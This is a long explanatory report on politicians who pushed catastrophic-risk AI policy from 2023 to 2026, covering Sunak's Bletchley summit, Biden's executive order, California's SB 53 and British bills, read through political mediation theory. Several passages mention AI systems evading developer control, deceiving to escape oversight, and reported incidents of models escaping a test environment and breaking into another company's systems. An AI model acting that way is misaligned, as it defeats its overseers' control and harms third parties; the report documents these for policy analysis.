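# Elected officials and ministers who championed catastrophic-risk policy for AI, 2023–2026

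## What a policy champion is, and what political mediation theory says about allies in office

Between 2023 and 2026, a few legislators, ministers and heads of government in Britain, the European Union and the United States tried to pass laws or set up public bodies to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. They included Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister; President Joe Biden; the two members of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the AI Act; and state legislators such as Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York.

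The record of these officials can help advocates outside government understand when an ally in office produces lasting policy and what outsiders can do to bring that about. Sociologists have asked the same questions about pensioners, environmentalists and the civil rights movement. One of their answers, political mediation theory, is specific enough to check against what happened with AI.

### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and compute thresholds

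Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, translating a contract and answering questions about chemistry. A model at the frontier in 2023 was well behind it by 2026, so a legislator who wants to regulate frontier AI has to find a fixed test for it even though the frontier keeps advancing.

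California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its text is in AGORA's database of AI legislation, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be used for a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers have extra duties if they and their affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In practice, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, this means companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

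Under the same statute, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a person done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts catastrophic risk with bias, misinformation and privacy, which it describes as more immediate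 risks.

The figure of 50 is not an established standard. The California State Assembly analysis of September 2025 uses "more than 50", but an Assembly committee analysis, apparently of an earlier draft of the bill, uses "more than 100 people". Both figures are far below the scale of the disasters that some advocates fear most, which extend to human extinction, and other jurisdictions chose their own wording.

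The main reason to count arithmetic, when the worry is about what a model can do, is that a company can know the count in advance. It can estimate the computation in a training run from the chips it plans to use and how long it plans to run them, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The criteria for that review support compute thresholds, because they call for a test that is simple, that outsiders can check, and that lets a developer tell before training whether the law will cover it.

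Computation is only a proxy for danger, as California's legislators acknowledged in their findings. They wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but wrote that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require separate legislation.

### Champions, gatekeepers and ordinary supporters

A champion is an official who writes, introduces, negotiates or publicly drives a measure. A gatekeeper is an official whose consent the measure needs, such as a governor with a veto or the leader of a chamber who decides which bills come to a vote. An ordinary supporter votes for the measure and does little else for it.

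These words describe a person's role in one measure, so the same senator can champion one bill and merely vote for the next. A head of government can be both champion and gatekeeper, as when a president signs an executive order that his own staff drafted. A governor who signs a bill that somebody else wrote and carried is its gatekeeper rather than its champion, though the signature matters a great deal.

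How many gatekeepers a measure meets depends on the constitution. The sociologists Amenta and Young (1999), in *Democratic States and Social Movements*, argue that separated powers create "veto" points, places where one branch can stop what another has started. This hurts people who want something new much more than people who like things as they are. Opponents of a bill need to win once, and its champion has to get past every office that can stop it. The United States is close to an extreme case in their account, since president, Congress and courts can each thwart the others, committees divide Congress further, and the states repeat the pattern. They also argue that winner-take-all elections, which both the United States and Britain use, discourage movements from founding parties and push them toward influencing the politicians already there. That would help explain why so much can hang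 on a single friendly legislator. (Their hypotheses mainly concern whether people mobilise in the first place, and they concede that comparative evidence on this is scarce. What carries over to champions is the reasoning, with no measured effect behind it.)

In each case that follows, an official led the push for a binding measure or a public institution aimed at catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The cases include failed bills, because the selection depends on what the official tried to do, but exclude speeches about the risk and laws on other AI issues, such as deepfakes or hiring algorithms. Because every case has a champion, the cases can show how champions fared and which parts of their work outlasted them, but not how often governments act without one.

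The choice of champion probably matters, and the legislator who cares most about an issue may be a poor choice to sponsor a bill on it. *Friends or Foes*, a study of the environmental movement's allies in the US Congress, followed more than 12,000 environmental bills from 1973 to 1996. Bills did better when the sponsor's environmental voting record was close to that of the median member, and worse when the sponsor stood at an extreme. The sponsor's position may not be the cause, because moderate sponsors may well write milder bills, which presumably pass more easily whoever sponsors them. Bills were also enacted faster when there were more environmental lobbying organisations, but protest by constituents made no difference to their speed.

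### The political mediation model

Sociologists have proposed several political mediation accounts. The version at issue here is that of Edwin Amenta and his co-authors, and Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, set it out in a review of the research. By a political movement they mean people and organisations who lack political power and who mobilise ordinary citizens, over a sustained period, to change society through the state. Lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences count as movement activity along with marches. Business and professional lobbies do not count as movements, because they already have their seat at the table. (Whether AI safety advocacy fits this definition is a question for later.)

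Earlier researchers had assumed that whatever helps a movement gather people also helps it win policy. One case that fits this assumption poorly is the Townsend Plan, an American organisation that campaigned in the 1930s for pensions of $200 a month for the elderly. It quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, but it could not present coherent testimony in Congress, and its mobilisers were often at odds with its understaffed Washington lobbyists. The $200 figure also hurt it, because the bills it sponsored offered less and opponents used the larger promise to turn the public against them.

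In the political mediation model, a movement needs a relatively large number of committed people and plausible claims to have any influence. Even these may not be enough, because officials make the decisions and have purposes of their own. They help when they see the movement as a means to those purposes or a threat to them. Their purposes include cementing a new electoral coalition, gaining in public opinion, and increasing support for the mission of a government bureau. A movement gets results by changing officials' calculations about whether to help, which is the "mediation" in the model's name.

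What a movement ought to do therefore depends on who is in office. If the government is supportive, and the civil servants in the field are professional and supportive too, limited or even symbolic protest will probably be enough. If the government is not supportive, or no agency has authority over the matter, the movement has to be more assertive.

Older writing divided tactics into disruptive ones, such as occupying a building, and assimilative ones, such as lobbying, and tended to treat the disruptive ones as stronger. Amenta and colleagues instead call an action assertive to the extent that it threatens, or promises, something officials value, which is often their position. They point out that politicians fear losing office much more than having their offices occupied, so a campaign to unseat a committee chair can be much more assertive than a sit-in.

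Amenta, Caren and Olasky tested the model in *Age for Leisure* (2005), using state-level data from the 1930s and 1940s on Old Age Assistance, then the main public support for the elderly, and a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions. They controlled for public opinion, which such studies often leave out. Legislators whom the Townsend organisation had endorsed significantly increased spending on old-age programmes once in office. Senators' willingness to vote for the pension bill also depended in part on the movement's electoral action. Both findings support the theory fairly directly.

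The wider evidence is extensive but weaker than it appears. The 2010 review covers 45 articles on 54 movements or movement organisations. Researchers found at least one positive link between the movement and a political outcome in 50 of the 54 cases. In 47 of those 50, the size of the effect varied with another factor, most often the partisan context (18 movements). Petrow studied American liberal movements together instead of one at a time, and likewise found that their effects on public opinion and voting in Congress were stronger in a favourable partisan context.

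There are two reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. First, researchers prefer to study big movements, which more often turn out to have influence. For the three movements with the most newspaper coverage (labour, black civil rights and feminism), only 3 of 24 analyses found weak influence or none; for all the others, 13 of 30 found weak, no or negative influence. A small movement should expect something nearer the second figure. Second, "the effect varied with something else" is an easy test to meet. Meeting it supports the general idea that politics mediates influence, but gives much less support to the specific claim that friendly governments need only a nudge while unfriendly ones need a threat.

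According to the review, movements have little or no influence on policies tied to a country's main political divisions, policies with high political or material stakes, military matters, and issues on which public opinion is very strong. Frontier AI arguably belongs in the high-stakes category and, to at least some extent, the military one. *Why U.S. Conservative Movements Are Winning* (2022) argues that conservative movements gained ground with unpopular policies mainly because of their relationship with the Republican Party and electoral rules that let that party govern without a majority of voters. It also argues that institutional obstacles to passing national legislation put progressive movements at a disadvantage because they need such legislation. Advocates of a federal AI safety law would face the same obstacles, whatever their politics.

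### The four stages of policymaking

Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into four stages, and a movement can influence one stage but have no effect on the next.

In the first stage, agenda setting, lawmakers begin to treat something as a problem they should deal with. The second stage settles the policy's content, which for an AI bill means deciding which companies it covers, what they must do and what happens if they don't. In the third, passage, the bill must get past gatekeepers and win the necessary votes and signatures. In the fourth, implementation, agencies write rules, hire staff and enforce the law, or fail to. A champion can be active at every stage but is perhaps hardest to replace at the second, where changing a few words can make a bill ineffective.

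Protest has the most influence on the agenda. The review describes work by Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule which found that environmental protests affected whether Congress held hearings. A plausible explanation, from a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on Soule's research, is that lawmakers read protest as a signal of what the public cares about. When they draft the text, they need other information, such as which species or nature reserves most urgently need protection, and they may turn to organisations with expertise for it. *It takes more than mass protests to drive change* (2019), a Stanford news story, uses Occupy Wall Street as a cautionary example. The movement made its point about inequality to many people, but it lacked organisations with access to the political system, which might have made the changes more lasting.

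Amenta and colleagues leave open why protest fades after the first stage. Protest itself may have narrow limits, or movements may keep using the slogans and structures that worked for recruiting, long after the task has changed.

Some evidence suggests that the effect of protest does not fade after the agenda stage. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a study by Jon Agnone of American environmental law from 1960 to 1998, in which each additional protest covered by the *New York Times* raised the likelihood of environmental legislation passing by 1.2%. Protest and favourable public opinion had more effect together than either had alone. The fund supports activists and has an interest in this conclusion, but the study appeared in a sociology journal and deserves weight. It need not contradict *Friends or Foes*, which tested whether protest by constituents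 sped up a given bill, while Agnone tested whether nationally reported protests made environmental laws more likely to pass. National protest could make Congress readier to legislate without helping any one sponsor's bill. It is safest to conclude that protest has the most effect at the agenda stage and that its later effects are disputed.

### Five expectations

The theory yields five expectations that the events of 2023 to 2026 can support or contradict. Amenta and colleagues state the first four, though they word one of them slightly more generally than it appears below. The last is inferred from their work.

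1. Mild advocacy works where officials are friendly. The authors say this directly, with the condition that the bureaucracy is friendly and competent as well as the government. It would count against them if a sympathetic government, with a capable agency at hand, did nothing until advocates threatened it.

2. Hostile contexts require electoral pressure. What the authors actually state is that such contexts require more assertive action. Elections are their leading example of it, and narrowing the claim to elections is an inference, if a short one. A strong law that got past unfriendly gatekeepers with nobody's seat at risk would be evidence against the narrow version.

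3. Officials act when the issue serves their goals. This is close to the centre of the theory and is also the hardest part of it to test. The authors accept that politicians pursue party principles and personal values as well as re-election, and with a list that long almost any act will fit after the event. The expectation has content only if "goals" means things that an observer could have identified beforehand, such as a seat, a coalition or an agency's standing. An official who kept pushing a measure at obvious cost to all of these would then be a counterexample.

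4. Large change needs several favourable conditions at once. For a national movement with far-reaching aims in the United States the authors name five: a favourable partisan context, an issue already on the agenda, strong organisation and mobilisation, credible claims addressed to both elites and the public, and plausible assertive action, such as electoral work that rewards friends and punishes opponents. They cite Marco Giugni for a sixth, public opinion on the movement's side. Getting an issue onto the agenda, or adding to a policy that already exists, seems to take far fewer. So a modest transparency law that passed with half the list missing would be no surprise, but a ban or a licensing system that did so would be.

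5. Gains written into law or agencies outlast gains that rest on a person. Nobody in these works puts it this way. Amenta and colleagues do describe policy as a source of benefits that continue to flow unless someone takes countervailing action, and they hold that secure implementation makes those benefits likelier over the long run. Amenta and Young add that a new programme can sustain the movement behind it: the Townsend movement grew most after Congress had passed the Social Security Act in 1935. None of this compares a statute with the personal commitment of a prime minister. The comparison is a reasonable extension, and an institution that withered as soon as its founder left would tell against it. Executive orders are the awkward case, since agencies carry them out much as they would a law, yet the next president can revoke them with a signature.

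## Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit and the British governments that followed

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024, was probably the first head of government to make catastrophic risk from AI a personal project. He founded a public institute to test frontier models and persuaded 28 countries to sign a text that mentions catastrophic harm, but he chose not to legislate. The Labour Party promised a law when it replaced him, but by December 2026, after more than two years in government under two prime ministers, it had not introduced one.

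A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons faces few of the obstacles that can stop a bill in the United States. Sunak had a majority, and Labour won a much larger one. So Britain lacks a law on catastrophic AI risk mainly because the people in office did not want one enough, and their reasons changed over time.

### How Sunak took up the issue

In March 2023 Sunak's government said that existing regulators would each deal with AI in their own field, according to Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). On May 24 he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading laboratories. Their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed and mentioned voluntary measures that the laboratories were considering. The three executives also agreed to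 work closely with Sunak's planned Foundation Model Taskforce, EM360Tech reported.

The taskforce was a small government team set up to study the most capable models. It started with £100 million, then a large sum for public research on AI safety. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently published an essay urging companies to slow the race toward what he called God-like AI.

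Michelle Donelan was the responsible secretary of state and headed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created that February. Chloe Smith stood in during Donelan's maternity leave, and she joined the May meeting, according to *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Viscount Camrose was the junior minister for AI. Matt Clifford, an investor, and Jonathan Black, a diplomat, prepared the international summit that Sunak announced in June.

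A week before the summit, Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he called himself "unashamedly optimistic" but spent much of the speech on the risks. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reported. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, highlighted his warning that humanity might lose control to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Sunak called this the extreme and least likely case, and told the public not to lose sleep over it.

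### What Bletchley Park made binding, and what it left voluntary

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak had been pressing other governments to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He largely got this wording in the Bletchley Declaration, which says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States, China and the European Union all signed it.

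The declaration gave governments no enforceable duties. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that nine companies, including the three whose heads Sunak had met in May, agreed to let governments test frontier models before release. However, a company could stop cooperating without penalty. Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a unit of Donelan's department with no statutory basis. It could test a model that a company chose to share, but it could not demand one or stop a release.

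When reporters asked after the October speech why he would not legislate, Sunak said that encouraging innovation had historically served Britain well and that it was "hard to regulate something if you don't fully understand it" (quoted in City AM's *Rishi Sunak*). On this view, the institute came first because it would provide the understanding that a good law needs.

That is a sensible order of work, but it leaves open when the government will know enough. Companies replace their best models every few months, so a government that waits for full understanding may wait indefinitely. A law requiring companies to report what they know also takes much less technical knowledge to write than one setting safety standards. On the day of the speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that Sunak was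 ignoring years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks.

Other critics thought he was worrying about the wrong harms. Unions and academics told the Morning Star, a left-wing daily, that his light-touch approach failed to protect workers from exploitation (*Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities*, 2023). More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter, co-organised by the Trades Union Congress, complaining that the summit shut out people already affected by AI and gave large technology companies too much say. Sunak invited more of this criticism by closing the event with a friendly on-stage interview of Elon Musk, who owned an AI company.

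The government replied that the institute would study the whole range of harms, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Existing regulators could already act on discrimination or unsafe products, but no public body was examining frontier models. On the criticism that the government favoured companies, Sunak said in the October speech that companies should not mark their own homework, and presented the institute as the alternative.

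The reply is fairly convincing about attention, since a government can study two kinds of harm at once. It is weaker about power, because the companies still decided what the institute could examine. Businesses were also divided over regulation. The Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' lobby, welcomed the promise not to rush regulation but also asked for "immediate effective governance" of AI (CBI, 2023). ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* described firms that wanted clearer rules than Sunak was offering.

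### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Bletchley summit was meant to be the first of a series, and each host since has put its own interests near the top of the programme. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next one in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. Sixteen companies promised there to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. This went further than anything agreed at Bletchley but was again voluntary.

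President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit, and used it to attract investment. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates that international rules should "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it". Labour was by then in office in Britain, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer did not attend. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Jackson treats Britain's decision as one of several signs that it was trying to stay on good terms with Washington. The British government said the text did too little on global governance and national security, an explanation compatible with Jackson's.

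Narendra Modi's government held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where the main topics were development and wider access to AI. Catastrophic risk had been the reason for the first summit, but at this one, the fourth, it was one topic among many. The change of host explains part of this shift. Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 probably contributed too, since no host could expect American support for a safety agreement after that.

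### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). Peter Kyle became technology secretary, replacing Donelan, who had lost her seat. In November 2024 he said he would bring in the law within a year. According to Jackson, one of its main purposes was to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

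This small step stalled even though companies had already accepted it in principle. In February 2025 anonymous Labour sources told the *Guardian* that ministers would not publish a bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether American criticism of European regulation was the cause. By the summer Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which delayed legislation further.

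In February 2025 Kyle also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Jackson writes that some observers saw the new name as a retreat from caution. That reading is doubtful for catastrophic risk, because Kyle said the institute would leave aside bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Critics who wanted more work on present harms had better reason to complain. That July the institute launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* includes a warning that today's control methods will probably not be sufficient for more capable systems.

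Starmer moved Kyle to another department in September 2025 and gave the technology post to Liz Kendall, with Kanishka Narayan as her junior minister for AI. Members of both houses kept asking about the bill. In November 2025 a peer asked Baroness Lloyd, who was answering for the government, when it would publish the consultation that was supposed to come before the bill (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Narayan wrote in January 2026 that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another written answer a month later, he argued that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, such as in a hospital or a bank.

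Point-of-use rules make sense for a tool that screens job applicants, but they are poorly suited to the danger the manifesto addressed, because a model that helps someone make a weapon or escapes its developer's control may do so outside any regulated sector. Narayan's phrase allowed exceptions, but he proposed none.

Kendall's main speech on AI, at the Royal United Services Institute in April 2026, was about sovereignty. She wanted Britain to back its own AI companies and develop a plan for chips, so that other countries could not do without Britain, according to DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. The King's Speech of May 13, which set out the government's legislative programme, contained 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation in a July debate, the minister pointed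 to a "regulation for growth" bill and the institute's work (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Supporters of legislation also disagreed about what it should cover. In published evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a witness complained that ministers had described the planned scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected this to leave systems such as ChatGPT largely untouched. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, wanted a law that applied across every sector (Holmes 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). Campaigners against extinction risk instead wanted a short bill covering only frontier systems.

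### The parliamentarians' statement and the superintelligence bill

Campaigners from ControlAI, a non-profit whose backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, have briefed British lawmakers one at a time since November 2024 and asked them to sign the group's short *Campaign Statement*. The statement acknowledges that specialised AI brings growth and better public services, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

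By May 5, 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had therefore signed. The signatories came from most of the main parties and included Camrose, a peer who had been Sunak's AI minister.

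Most of the signatures came from briefings. ControlAI's British subscribers sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, but according to the same post, those emails produced only five to ten signatures. ControlAI says that it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians, so a large share of those it met must have signed, although lawmakers who agree to a meeting on extinction risk are probably receptive already. Signing demands very little of a politician, so most of these people are ordinary supporters at best, as the previous section uses the term.

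Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors", the inputs that could help someone build it.

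ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage British security by neutralising, displacing or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or similar authorities. Unlike a compute threshold, this definition describes the danger directly. But a developer cannot check before training whether a model will meet it, and experts could easily disagree afterwards about whether it has. In practice, the bill's effect would depend almost entirely on how the government defined precursors.

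Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister to support the bill and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their requests went much further than the earlier statement, which did not mention a ban, so the two totals do not measure support for the same thing.

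The government refused to back Sobel's bill but said it was "exploring" narrower action on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The government's September 7 update on AI policy had listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that Sobel's would get little further than its second reading, the first full debate, which Parliament had scheduled for November 13.

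### Andy Burnham's government

The 70 wrote to Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister on July 20, 2026. On taking office, Burnham removed Kendall and Kyle from government and dissolved DSIT, which Sunak had created. He kept Narayan as AI minister and made him the first holder of that job to attend cabinet, Milligan and Bergen report in *UK PM Burnham names Kanishka Narayan as first AI minister*. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that some AI policy staff moved to a new department around the prime minister.

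Burnham had previously shown little interest in AI. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic reported similar incidents. Narayan responded in October by promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

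Britain had also stayed out of a Finnish-led declaration in favour of compulsory testing before release, which more than 20 countries supported. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who wanted Britain to sign, said in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that ministers want to stay in step with Washington partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. If he is right, Sunak's voluntary arrangement has become a reason not to introduce a compulsory one, because the institute depends on American companies' permission to see frontier models and could lose that access if the government threatened them with a law.

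The same institute also seems to have changed Burnham's mind. In late November its staff warned him in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. At about the same time, hackers apparently using AI tools disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. One commentator in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* said it took these two events to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

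On November 30 Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point, because AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. He said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks for human control over AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on their risk management, and protection against misuse. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence. He conceded that the existing approach might not always be enough (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026), but he announced no frontier AI bill.

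Burnham's programme is close to Sunak's of 2023, with an international text, voluntary cooperation from laboratories and more money for the institute. But the government can no longer claim ignorance. The institute has tested frontier models for three years on a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart, by the figures in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It has outlasted the prime minister who founded it and the department that housed it, and it had enough standing to alarm a prime minister from the other party. Sunak argued that understanding should come before law. Britain now has much of that understanding, and the remaining obstacles are mostly political: growth, relations with Washington and the institute's own access.

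### Sunak after office

Sunak returned to the backbenches. In October 2025 he became a paid senior adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, whose chief executive he had met at Downing Street in May 2023. He said he would give the pay to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he had founded with his wife.

The objection is that a former prime minister knows what the government has discussed in private and still has friends there, and an AI company facing possible regulation could profit from both. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted former ministers' jobs, raised this concern. It allowed the appointments on condition that he did not lobby the British government for the companies or use privileged information. Those conditions depended largely on his good faith, since the committee had no power to punish a breach.

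Some people also see the jobs as confirmation that Sunak was too close to the laboratories all along, but the dates offer only limited support for this. He declined to legislate, for reasons he gave in public, two years before he took the jobs, and Labour governments with no such jobs in prospect have made the same choice. Still, the jobs make his decision harder to defend to anyone who suspected the companies' influence in 2023.

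## President Biden's executive order and its reversal

On October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, President Joe Biden imposed a legal duty on companies building frontier AI, a step Sunak had declined to take. He used an executive order, which needs no vote in Congress. The duty lasted less than fifteen months because Donald Trump cancelled the order on the day he returned to the presidency. In 2026 Trump began to rebuild a small part of Biden's programme on a voluntary basis.

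### What the order required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long in the Federal Register. Much of it concerns discrimination, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Its fourth section contains the provisions on catastrophic risk, which apply to what Biden called "dual-use foundation models".

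These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, presumably because someone who steals or copies a model can often remove them.

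Biden also set a provisional compute threshold. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better test, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the government about:

- training runs under way or planned;
- who held the finished model, and how they protected it from theft;
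- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, including any tests on biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

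These were all reporting requirements. A company whose tests showed that its model could help someone build a weapon had to tell the Commerce Department, but the order gave the department no power to stop the model's release.

Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. Republican critics objected that Congress had written the law for wartime production and had never meant it for overseeing software. The Republican Party's July 2024 platform promised to repeal the order.

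### The officials who carried it

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, ran the White House's AI work, with Ben Buchanan as special adviser on AI and Arati Prabhakar as the president's science adviser. In July 2023 they obtained voluntary safety promises from seven leading companies, and the order later made part of those promises mandatory.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was then responsible for most of the work on frontier models. Her department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London on November 1, 2023, as the Bletchley summit began. She championed the institute, but her idea of AI safety was broader than catastrophic risk. In the same speech, she argued that a faulty algorithm that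 cuts a patient off from health care is an existential matter for that patient, and that governments should deal with such harms too.

Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the order at the White House, as the institute's first director. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. These agreements were voluntary, like the British ones.

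Harris lost the presidential election that November, and she, Biden, Raimondo, Reed, Buchanan and Prabhakar all left office on January 20, 2025. Kelly resigned in February and later joined Anthropic. A single election had removed everyone who championed the policy, whereas legislators who lose a fight over a bill usually keep their seats and can try again.

### Why one signature could undo it

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. No committee has to schedule it and no senator can block it, but the president may use only the powers that the Constitution or an earlier Congress has granted. These powers allowed Biden to demand information under an old statute, but not to create a licensing system or to guarantee the institute money and a legal existence beyond his term.

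A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without showing that it failed, holding a hearing or winning a vote. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, along with many of Biden's other actions. The notes to the U.S. Code record it as item "ggg" in the long list of those revoked that day.

A finished regulation is harder to remove than an executive order, because an agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services, and in September it proposed another on regular reporting by frontier developers. It completed neither before Biden left office. Three days after the revocation, Trump issued a further order (Federal Register, 2025) telling his advisers to review every policy and regulation that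 agencies had adopted under Biden's order, but they found little on frontier models that would have been hard to repeal.

Biden would very likely have failed if he had asked Congress for a law instead, because Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The order also had a lasting effect on state law. California's legislators later used its threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, which a president cannot revoke by executive order.

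### What became of the AI Safety Institute

The institute continued after the reporting duty ended. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept testing models with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concentrated on national security. In 2026 Trump decided that the government should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

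CAISI survived, but with unstable leadership and a small budget. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. CAISI still had no permanent head in November. It receives $10 million a year, far less than its British counterpart. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding.

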